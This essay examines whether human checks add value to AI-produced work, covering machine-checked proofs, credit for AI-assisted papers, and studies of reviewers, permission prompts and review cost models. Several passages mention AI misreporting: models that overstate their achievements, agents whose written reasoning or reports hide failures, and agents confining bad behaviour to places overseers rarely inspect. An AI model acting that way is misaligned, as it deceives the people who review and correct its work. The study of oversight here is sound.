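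Lean now does most of the work of checking proofs. A small program called a kernel tests each step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it holds. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof within a day of its release. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result.

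People still had to make sure that the computer had proved the right thing, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass every kernel. Here the statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

People had more to examine in the invariant subspace paper. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no machine checks whether the Lean version matches the printed one, and that Anthropic published a list of differences. In Lean, for example, the operator is a limit in a weaker sense than in the paper. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) checked the formal statement definition by definition and confirmed that it expresses the original problem. The auditors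 also tested one of their own checkers with a seeded error. They withheld an axiom that the proof needs, and the checker rejected the proof.

This human part is real, since a wrong definition could make the whole result worthless, but it is small and shrinking. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to check all 175,187 files. After the announcement, about ninety people and their coding agents also examined a rival 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements false as printed, and that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

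Richard DeMillo, the computer scientist who writes the blog Number 10, complains that enthusiasts treat opaque machine-checked proofs as beyond question and bypass the debate that makes mathematics reliable. This objection is weak for the Riemann proof, because so many independent checkers agree, but stronger for software and engineering, where the hard part is often specifying what the system should do.

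In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI also found that the two models it used overstated their achievements in their write-ups. In both cases an expert had to notice the problem, so the value of the human contribution depends on how often experts notice such problems.

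### Explaining and understanding

When the Riemann proof came out, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. He had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

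AI also began to explain the proof, which for a few days had looked like the obvious job for people. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, with a reading guide. Rubinstein published a 265-page guide written with three AI systems. Cătălin Badea wrote a walkthrough of the invariant subspace construction.

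The explanations are far from finished. Rubinstein's guide, which he calls a work in progress, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. The mathematician Terence Tao judges AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivialities and rush the interesting parts. Tao's complaint is about quality, though, and AI has been improving quickly on most things people complain about.

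AI may not be able to take over understanding. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* quotes a symposium speaker who thought that people might soon outsource thinking but that "you have to do the understanding for yourself". The mathematician David Bessis builds on the same idea, which he takes from William Thurston. Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. On this view, the product of mathematics is understanding, and theorems and proofs are ways of getting it. A proof that nobody understands is therefore unfinished, and no machine can finish it without people, because understanding exists only in someone's head.

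Thurston supported this with a story from his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field because they thought he would leave them little to prove. He came to believe that he had given them results when they wanted a way of thinking, and in his later work on three-dimensional spaces he worked much harder to share how he thought. The parallel with 2026 is uncomfortable because OpenAI has released hundreds of results this year, and Pagel reports that few people, if any, fully understand them.

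The premise is open to question. Mathematicians have published thousands of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. All of them became unconditional in November, and would have even if nobody ever understood the proof. Someone who needs a theorem to be true, for instance to rely on an algorithm, now has what they need. Pagel answers that hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, so its truth was almost the least interesting part of the news. The excitement is about the new links between branches of mathematics that may lie somewhere in the proof's millions of lines. This is a good answer for the Riemann hypothesis but a poorer one for results that surprised people, such as the invariant subspace counterexample.

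The last step of the argument also has a gap. Even if only a person can have human understanding, that does not mean the person contributes to research by having it. A student who grasps a proof that Claude has explained to her benefits from mathematics, much as a listener benefits from music. If AI explained everything perfectly, people would still do all the human understanding, but they might add nothing to what anyone else knows.

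Understanding contributes to research when it leads to a further insight, for instance when the student sees that the method should work on another problem or notices that a formal definition is subtly wrong. We don't know whether people will keep doing this better than AI, and arguments about the true purpose of mathematics cannot settle the question. If understanding is valuable in itself, it belongs under the fourth purpose, the good of the person. Whether it keeps that value when AI has already produced the same insight is a separate question.

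### Taking responsibility

The last possible human contribution is taking responsibility for the work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, as summarized by the London Mathematical Society (2026), asks researchers to disclose their use of AI tools, take responsibility for the correctness of their results and cite earlier work properly.

Alpöge's case shows that a person can take responsibility for a proof without understanding all of it. He had good reason to believe the proof was correct because the proof checker's kernel had accepted it, and he can answer questions and correct any errors. A scientist who signs an AI-written study in a field without proof checkers has no such assurance. Unless she has examined the work, her claim to take responsibility only gives readers someone to blame if the study is wrong.

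Although Claude signed the invariant subspace paper, in practice the company that makes Claude answers for it, along with the researchers who confirmed it. After Gallardo and Cowen withdrew their proof, they promised to make no more announcements until other specialists had reviewed the work. They had reputations to protect, and other mathematicians could hold them to that promise. It is hard to see what such a promise would be worth from a model that its maker may replace within months.

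Citation has already been a problem in AI research. OpenAI corrected its announcement of a Navier–Stokes result to acknowledge the contribution of Spanish researchers, RTVE reported in *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026). One of them said, "The method is ours." Their work was a human contribution to an AI result, but a list of who approved what would have omitted them because they had no part in the project that produced it.

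### Who should get the credit?

Mathematicians have traditionally given most credit to whoever proves a theorem first. Tao wants them to care less about being first and more about what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining and refereeing proofs and eventually giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money until visitors arrive who can make it, and gold becomes too plentiful to work as a currency. They would recognize exposition, teaching and synthesis, which Thurston once described as "non-credit-producing".

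These proposals concern what to reward, but journals and hiring committees also need to decide how much of a particular paper to credit to its named author. Imagine a mathematician who hears an open question about networks at a conference, likes it, and gives it to a widely available AI system, which returns a twelve-page proof and a Lean file. She submits both under her own name and discloses that she chose the problem and the AI did the rest.

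Qi Guo proposes crediting an author only with what standard AI tools can't reproduce. Suppose a paper proves a result about networks. If an editor gives the question to those tools and gets a similar proof, the author is credited only with choosing the problem. If the tools also suggest that question when the editor asks for good open problems about networks, the author gets no credit for choosing it either.

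Subtraction is strict and fairly objective, but it has practical problems. Somebody has to decide which tools are standard, and a paper that earned its author credit in March may be reproducible by December, so the editor would have to use the tools that were available when the author did the work. Those tools must also not have had access to the paper, or they may repeat it, a problem Epoch AI had with newer models. And a system may solve a problem only once in twenty attempts. If the author kept trying until it succeeded, a single rerun will probably fail, and she will get credit for the whole proof.

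The computer scientist Martin Monperrus is more generous. He thinks it is enough for a person to direct the work, validate the result and be accountable for it. The imagined author directed the work, if only by choosing the problem, and she is accountable because her name is on it. If she ran the Lean file through a kernel and made sure that the formal statement matched her question, she also validated the proof about as well as anyone could, perhaps in an afternoon. If she just passed on what the AI system gave her, she does not meet the standard. The standard depends heavily on how much checking counts as validation. Without some evidence that the person would have noticed a fault, someone like the official who approves thirty reports an hour before publication can meet all three conditions on paper.

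A journal could also give each paper two separate certifications, one for whether the result is sound and another for what the person contributed. A paper with a correct and useful theorem whose author did little would do well on the first and badly on the second. This removes the temptation to reject the paper, or to exaggerate the author's part to get it published. The journal would still need a way to grade the person's contribution, and the obvious one is to ask what the paper would lose without it.

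The right choice depends on what the credit is for. Someone who wants to rely on the theorem needs to know that it is sound and that someone will correct it if it is not, so Monperrus's conditions are suitable for that reader. A university deciding whether to hire the author wants to know what she can do that its own AI subscription cannot, so it should subtract what the AI could have done from her contribution. That leaves her choice of a good problem, which is only weak evidence of skill at choosing problems because it comes from one paper.

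## Do people who review AI's work catch its errors?

A computer can do most of the checking for a mathematical proof written in Lean, but usually not for an AI-written safety report, data analysis or computer program. Human review improves these only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. Test results so far are discouraging, though people were not good at catching errors before AI either.

### Peer review before AI

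In the best-known test, which comes from medicine, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers that had already been through peer review, then sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found only 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* notes that nearly a quarter found one or none. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* reports that training and mentoring schemes for reviewers have had little effect, and that reviewers' performance may even decline with time.

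Journals usually rely on more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently catch 30 per cent of major errors, together they catch about two thirds. The true figure is probably lower because some errors are hard for everybody to spot.

Many mistakes reach print. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers about AI. People examined each one and confirmed 263, more than four per paper. They considered 86 of these substantive. In a separate test, the checker caught only 60 per cent of planted errors, so the papers probably contained other mistakes that it missed.

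AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. The worst system that Litvak tested caught 30 of the 100 planted errors, about the same share as the *BMJ*'s reviewers and less than half as many as the best system. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught 82 per cent of general errors planted in astrophysics papers and 84 per cent of those in machine-learning papers, but two others caught almost nothing. The *BMJ*'s reviewers had different papers and different errors, so these figures do not show how far the best AI is ahead of people, but they make it hard to defend unaided human review as the standard for judging everything else.

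### Unreliable aids and rare errors

Working with an automated aid can also make people worse at catching errors. In the late 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, while students without an aid missed about 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

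Professional pilots made similar errors in later simulations. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such experiments in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They also found that practice alone does not overcome complacency.

Other research tests whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. Searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Later experiments suggested that when targets were rare, people became less ready to report one, while their ability to tell whether one was present (their sensitivity, or d′) hardly changed.

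This predicts that people will get worse at reviewing AI's work as AI gets better. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 reports, a tenth of them faulty, and the reviewer behaves like Wolfe's searchers. She catches 840 of the 1,000 faulty reports and misses 160. If a better system cuts the share of faulty reports to 1 per cent, she catches 70 of the 100 and misses 30.

The people who use the reports are much better off, because 30 faulty ones reach them instead of 160. But she is almost twice as likely to miss any given fault, and the same amount of reading now removes 70 faults instead of 840. She may do worse than in this example, since the errors that a better system still makes may also be harder to spot. On the other hand, Wolfe's searchers spent seconds on each image, and someone who spends a day on a report may be less prone to the effect.

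### Does better AI make people try less?

A reviewer may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Dell'Acqua models this choice in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter can study an application, which always reveals whether the candidate is good but takes effort *C*. Or she can follow the AI's signal, which gives the probability *P* that the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1, so studying is worth 1 − *C*, while following the AI is worth *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. She therefore studies the application only when *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

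If *C* is 0.2, she studies an application when the AI leaves her less than 80 per cent sure about the candidate. A more precise AI leaves her unsure about fewer candidates, so she studies fewer applications. She makes mistakes only when the AI is somewhere between useless and perfect, because she studies every application if it is useless and can safely study none if it is perfect. Improving a poor AI can therefore make her decisions worse. She is still behaving sensibly, because she saves effort where the AI is probably right.

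The model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, which Dell'Acqua accepts is unrealistic. If effort made the recruiter more likely to be right, but not certain, there could still be a dip, but a good enough AI would leave her more accurate than she was without it.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job. The applications used data from real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew which of them were good at mathematics. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received recommendations from AIs of differing quality and knew roughly how good their AI was. Recruiters with the better of two imperfect AIs spent less time on each application than those with the weaker one, and more often chose the candidate their AI recommended. Dell'Acqua also reports that they were less accurate.

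The result on accuracy is fragile. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated from the original paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence, and even then only barely. Collins doubts that the difference would replicate, but is more confident in the finding about time and effort.

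Collins also points out a much larger gap, between the better AI and the recruiters who used it. The AI was right 85 per cent of the time, so they would have been about 11 percentage points more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. They tried less hard than the other group and still overrode the AI too often, so if they were there to improve the results, their contribution was worse than a ceremonial one.

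People can also accept bad advice from AI. In a book extract published by Big Think, Ethan Mollick describes an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem with misleading data. They got it right 84 per cent of the time without AI, but only 60 to 70 per cent of the time with it. Telling them to trust AI less, or telling the recruiters, who rejected good advice, to trust it more, would not have taught either group to recognise which advice was good.

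### Reviewers of AI-written code

Software projects have records of people reviewing AI's work over months, outside a laboratory. Programmers propose changes to a shared project by submitting a "pull request", which somebody else reviews before the change goes in. AI agents now submit pull requests too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, and who wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. They divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths and compared the first tenth with the last.

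| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers did not approve everything, even in the last tenth, when about half the reviews neither approved the code nor formally asked for changes. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest did not change.

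Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, in which case their trust was justified. They may have been overloaded, since the median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Or they may have slipped into approving code out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, mainly because line-by-line comments fell by 22 per cent and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most.

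Rising approvals and falling comments are weaker evidence of careless review than they seem. Even a careful reviewer has less to say about better code, so the same pattern would appear if the agents had earned reviewers' trust. The number of comments is only an indirect measure of how closely reviewers read the code.

The comparison with human-written code has a similar problem. In the same projects, approvals of people's code fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approvals of agents' code rose from 30.7 to 41.7 per cent between January and July, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone. But approvals might also have diverged because agents improved and people did not, and all four main agents in the study received updates during the year.

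Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date. Approvals rose with experience and hardly at all with the date, which suggests that updates to the agents don't explain the rise. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Experience could also lead to better code, since a reviewer who assigns the agent's tasks may learn which ones it does well.

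Workload has the least support of the three explanations. Reviews that took longer to arrive were not clearly more likely to end in approval, though a growing backlog could still have made reviewers hurry.

The data cannot settle the matter because they contain no measure of the code's quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The pull requests stayed about the same size, but nobody checked how many faults they contained or how many the reviewers missed. Deliberately adding errors to the code in some early and some late reviews would have answered the question.

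Yu and colleagues argue that whatever the cause, the practical outcome is the same: more code goes in with less scrutiny. But the cause matters a great deal to the software's users. If the agents had proved reliable, reviewers were sensibly saving time, but if reviewers were approving out of habit, they were probably letting in faults they would once have caught.

### People supervising agents

An agent working on someone's computer often has to ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. That rate alone does not show whether the users are careless.

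In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to use an AI agent, and once in each session replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent among those who had already answered at least 50 requests.

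This is consistent with approval fatigue, though people who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them, and developers may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rate for the testers or the automated check. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers for their approval to be much of a safeguard.

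People did better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40 per cent of these seven. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since 88 per cent of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without the phone call, the figure falls to 32 per cent.

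Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language and had only 18 decisions to make. More than a third of the actions they reviewed went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which would produce a difference in this direction, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap this explains.

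Another of Yan's results suggests that the number of requests is not the whole problem. Participants who first set rules about what the assistant could do had to decide on only about 11 actions on average, yet they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests from AI agents, allowing more than one answer. Forty-eight per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skim them, and 21 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that manual approval defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

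Of those surveyed, 77 per cent said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. That is sensible, provided the request shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had been set to act without asking. In 31, the user approved a request that gave too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions, so reading the request more carefully would not help.

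Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely watched agents at work. Many looked instead at something easier to read. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. One reads the plan and objects if something looks wrong, but said, "I don't care what it does in between." Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's own summary of its changes. Some trusted the agent most on unfamiliar work, such as code that used a software library they had never used.

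People do exercise judgement when they review an agent's plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan is usually short, and people know whether it describes what they want. But approving a plan does not show that the agent followed it. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Tests are also limited because they catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and the agent often writes the tests too.

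The alternative is to read the record of what the agent did, but this is often too long. Mitchell and colleagues write that it can contain the agent's reasoning, the tools it chose and the instructions it gave them, its changes of plan, and its exchanges with other agents. Even someone who read all of it could be misled, because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports may conceal failures.

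Reviewing the finished product is slow too. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners. One estimated that reviewing AI-written code takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". A reviewer who runs such code will find nothing wrong, but whoever has to change it later will have trouble.

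### Reviewing AI-written research

Nobody seems to have repeated the *BMJ* trial with AI-written papers, and there is even less evidence on AI-written policy analysis. The closest test so far may be *EduPanel*, in which experts caught 44 per cent of the errors planted in AI's assessments of teaching. That is a larger share than the *BMJ*'s reviewers found in papers by people, although the tasks were very different. It is too early to conclude that AI's errors are harder to catch than human ones.

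Readers can also be biased against AI-written research. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke on German theses, in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. This bias does not help reviewers find errors.

People may also be most overconfident where checking is hardest. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and academic staff four mathematical problems that they could use ChatGPT to solve. On the hardest problem, only 48 per cent of the answers were right, and participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. This evidence is weak because that round of the study had only 23 participants and no comparison group.

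The amount of AI-written research is a more immediate problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents topics in optimisation theory and physical science and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Some of the results have machine-checked proofs, which are strong evidence for those results. For the others, how reassuring this is depends on how well the researchers can spot errors, which nobody has measured.

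Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a survey of 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. Of those who save time by using AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The rest spend a quarter or less, which may be enough for a literature search but not for a statistical analysis.

Journals have always assumed that authors check their work before submitting it, but Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that this no longer holds when one person can produce more than they can read. Peer reviewers who miss two thirds of major errors do limited harm if the authors have already removed most of them. But if the authors haven't read the paper, all its errors reach the reviewers, who will probably miss most of them.

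## When is a human check worth making, and how should it be arranged?

A reviewer who misses most faults can be worse than no reviewer, because she may also damage work that was fine. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 2 per cent, or 20, are faulty. The reviewer catches 40 per cent of the faulty drafts and wrongly changes 3 per cent of the sound ones. She repairs 8 drafts and spoils about 29, so about 41 faulty drafts go out instead of 20.

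Her sensitivity (d′) is about 1.6, the same as in Gan and Gan's example, so she is not especially bad at the job. But there are 49 sound drafts for every faulty one, so her false alarms outweigh her catches even at a low false-alarm rate. At her hit and false-alarm rates, review improves the drafts only if more than about 7 per cent of them are faulty. Being slower to object would hardly help, because even with the best threshold for her skill, she would repair about one draft in the thousand and spoil slightly fewer.

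The answer here would change if a missed fault did nearly four times as much harm as a spoiled draft. It would also change if she could only flag a draft for someone else to examine, because a false alarm would then mostly waste time.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so they were right about 64 per cent of the time, 11 points less than if they had accepted all the advice. They were online volunteers rather than car dealers, but they also had many errors to catch, because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

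### When people improve on AI

The best-known summary of such experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

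The result depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. One team tested several tasks using the same set-up and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. When it was identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

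*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think the problem was fading. Newer evidence is less encouraging. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35.

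The second figure is less certain than the first. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, and removing outliers cut the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the AI systems tested must be well behind current ones. That probably makes the outlook for human review worse, because as AI improves, more tasks fall into the group where adding people did harm.

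People can still help a strong AI if they make different mistakes than it does. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 medical cases in which groups that combined people and AI diagnosed more accurately than groups of only people or only AI. The people and the AI made different errors, which tended to cancel out.

### How much checking pays

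In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher adapts a formula from the theory of naval searches to work out how long someone should spend checking an AI's draft. Suppose the draft has a probability *q* of containing a fault. If there is one, a reviewer who looks for *V* minutes finds it with probability

1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault. The first minutes of checking achieve the most. A fault that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one that she misses costs somebody *c* minutes later. The expected total, in minutes, is

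*V* + *qR* + *q*(*c* − *R*) exp(−*V*/κ)

Checking for slightly longer adds to the first term and shrinks the last. At the start, each minute of checking saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes of later trouble. This is more than the minute it costs only if *q* is above a threshold:

*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves only one minute. That happens when *V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†).

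If κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 (ten hours lost to a missed fault), the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent.

| Drafts that are faulty | Best checking time | Faults found | Faulty drafts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

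A better AI therefore speeds up the work but does not reduce the number of faulty drafts that get through, because a sensible reviewer spends less time on each draft as drafts improve. That number falls only when the error rate drops below the threshold at which she stops checking altogether. So a low catch rate is not proof of carelessness. In the table, the reviewer who finds 15 per cent of faults is doing her job as well as the one who finds 97 per cent.

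She has to know how reliable the AI is. If 10 per cent of drafts are faulty and she believes that 1 per cent are, she saves about 12 minutes on each draft but causes about 46 minutes of extra trouble later. Overestimating the fault rate by the same factor wastes only about 7 minutes, so trusting an AI too little loses much less time than trusting it too much.

This is also why an organisation can't stop checking just because the AI seems good. It has to estimate the error rate from drafts that somebody has checked. If the true rate is *q*, the chance that *k* drafts in a row have no faults is (1 − *q*)^*k*. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *q*†, an organisation needs about 3/*q*† consecutive clean audits, which in this example is 352. This assumes that the auditors catch every fault. If they caught only 40 per cent, like the reviewer at the start of this section, the organisation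 would need about 880 clean audits.

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people. An AI reviewer checked financial briefs written by AI, some with a planted wrong figure. It could look up each of nine figures in company filings, and its instructions gave the cost of a look-up and of a missed error. When 30 per cent of briefs were faulty and the reviewer knew it, no wrong figure got through. When it was wrongly told that only 3 per cent were faulty, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model predicts that a reviewer will vary its effort smoothly, but when this one knew the true rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing.

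### What the model leaves out

The reviewer in this model never mistakes a sound draft for a faulty one. If 2 per cent of drafts are faulty, the model's recommended checking time is more than four minutes, yet the reviewer at the start of this section doubled the number of faulty drafts at that same error rate. Anyone using the formula should first find out how often the reviewer spoils sound drafts.

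The model, which implies that a patient reviewer will eventually find any fault, also fails when she shares the AI's misconception, for instance because both rely on the same flawed study. Faults can also be correlated. If an AI system misunderstands one class of chemicals, it may repeat the mistake in every report about them, and 352 clean reports on other chemicals would not reveal it.

Deliberate errors are even harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could limit its bad behaviour to those areas. Clean audits would then show only that the agent behaves well where it expects to be inspected.

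In the model, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 hours counts the same as certainly losing one hour. This is reasonable for losses that an organisation can absorb many times over, but not for a disaster it would not survive. Even when the organisation could absorb the loss, high stakes make it hard to justify stopping the checks. If a missed fault wasted 1,000 hours instead of ten, the organisation would need about 36,000 clean audits before it could stop.

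### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people for their own judgement first can stop an AI's answer from swaying them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

They calculated how this would have performed on ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. On all ten, it beat the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The average margin was 4.5 percentage points. People who had been wrong adopted the AI's correct advice only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was correct.

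The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. It also does worse when the AI is wrong. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 per cent of the time, while people who had reached the right answer themselves kept it 80 per cent of the time when the AI advised a wrong one. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, but an organisation that wants a person mainly to guard against the AI's mistakes might choose the usual arrangement.

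With a very good AI, the procedure can be worse than using no people at all. It amounts to a majority vote among the AI and two people, so it beats the AI alone only if both people correct the AI more often than both wrongly outvote it. If people are right with probability *p*, the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, this requires

(1 − *a*)*p*² > *a*(1 − *p*)²

People who are right 70 per cent of the time can improve an AI only if it is right less than about 84 per cent of the time. For people who are right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is almost 99 per cent.

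*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians gained no clear benefit from judging cases before seeing the AI's opinion. Those who saw the AI's opinion at the start scored 85 per cent on diagnostic cases, and those who consulted it as a second opinion scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87 per cent. Asking for a judgement first may therefore be more useful for testing reviewers than for improving their decisions.

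### Pauses and written reasons

Mitchell and colleagues propose interrupting people at important moments with questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" and letting them delay or decline seeing the AI's answer. According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier research found that requiring more effort from users to accept advice reduces overreliance. However, users may like such systems less.

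People who rely less on an AI may simply be rejecting more of its answers, including the right ones. To justify a compulsory pause, an organisation would need to show that the pause makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones (raises d′), or at least that the errors it prevents matter more than the good work it blocks. A one-minute pause on each of 50 requests also takes most of an hour, so it makes sense to reserve pauses for actions that are hard to undo.

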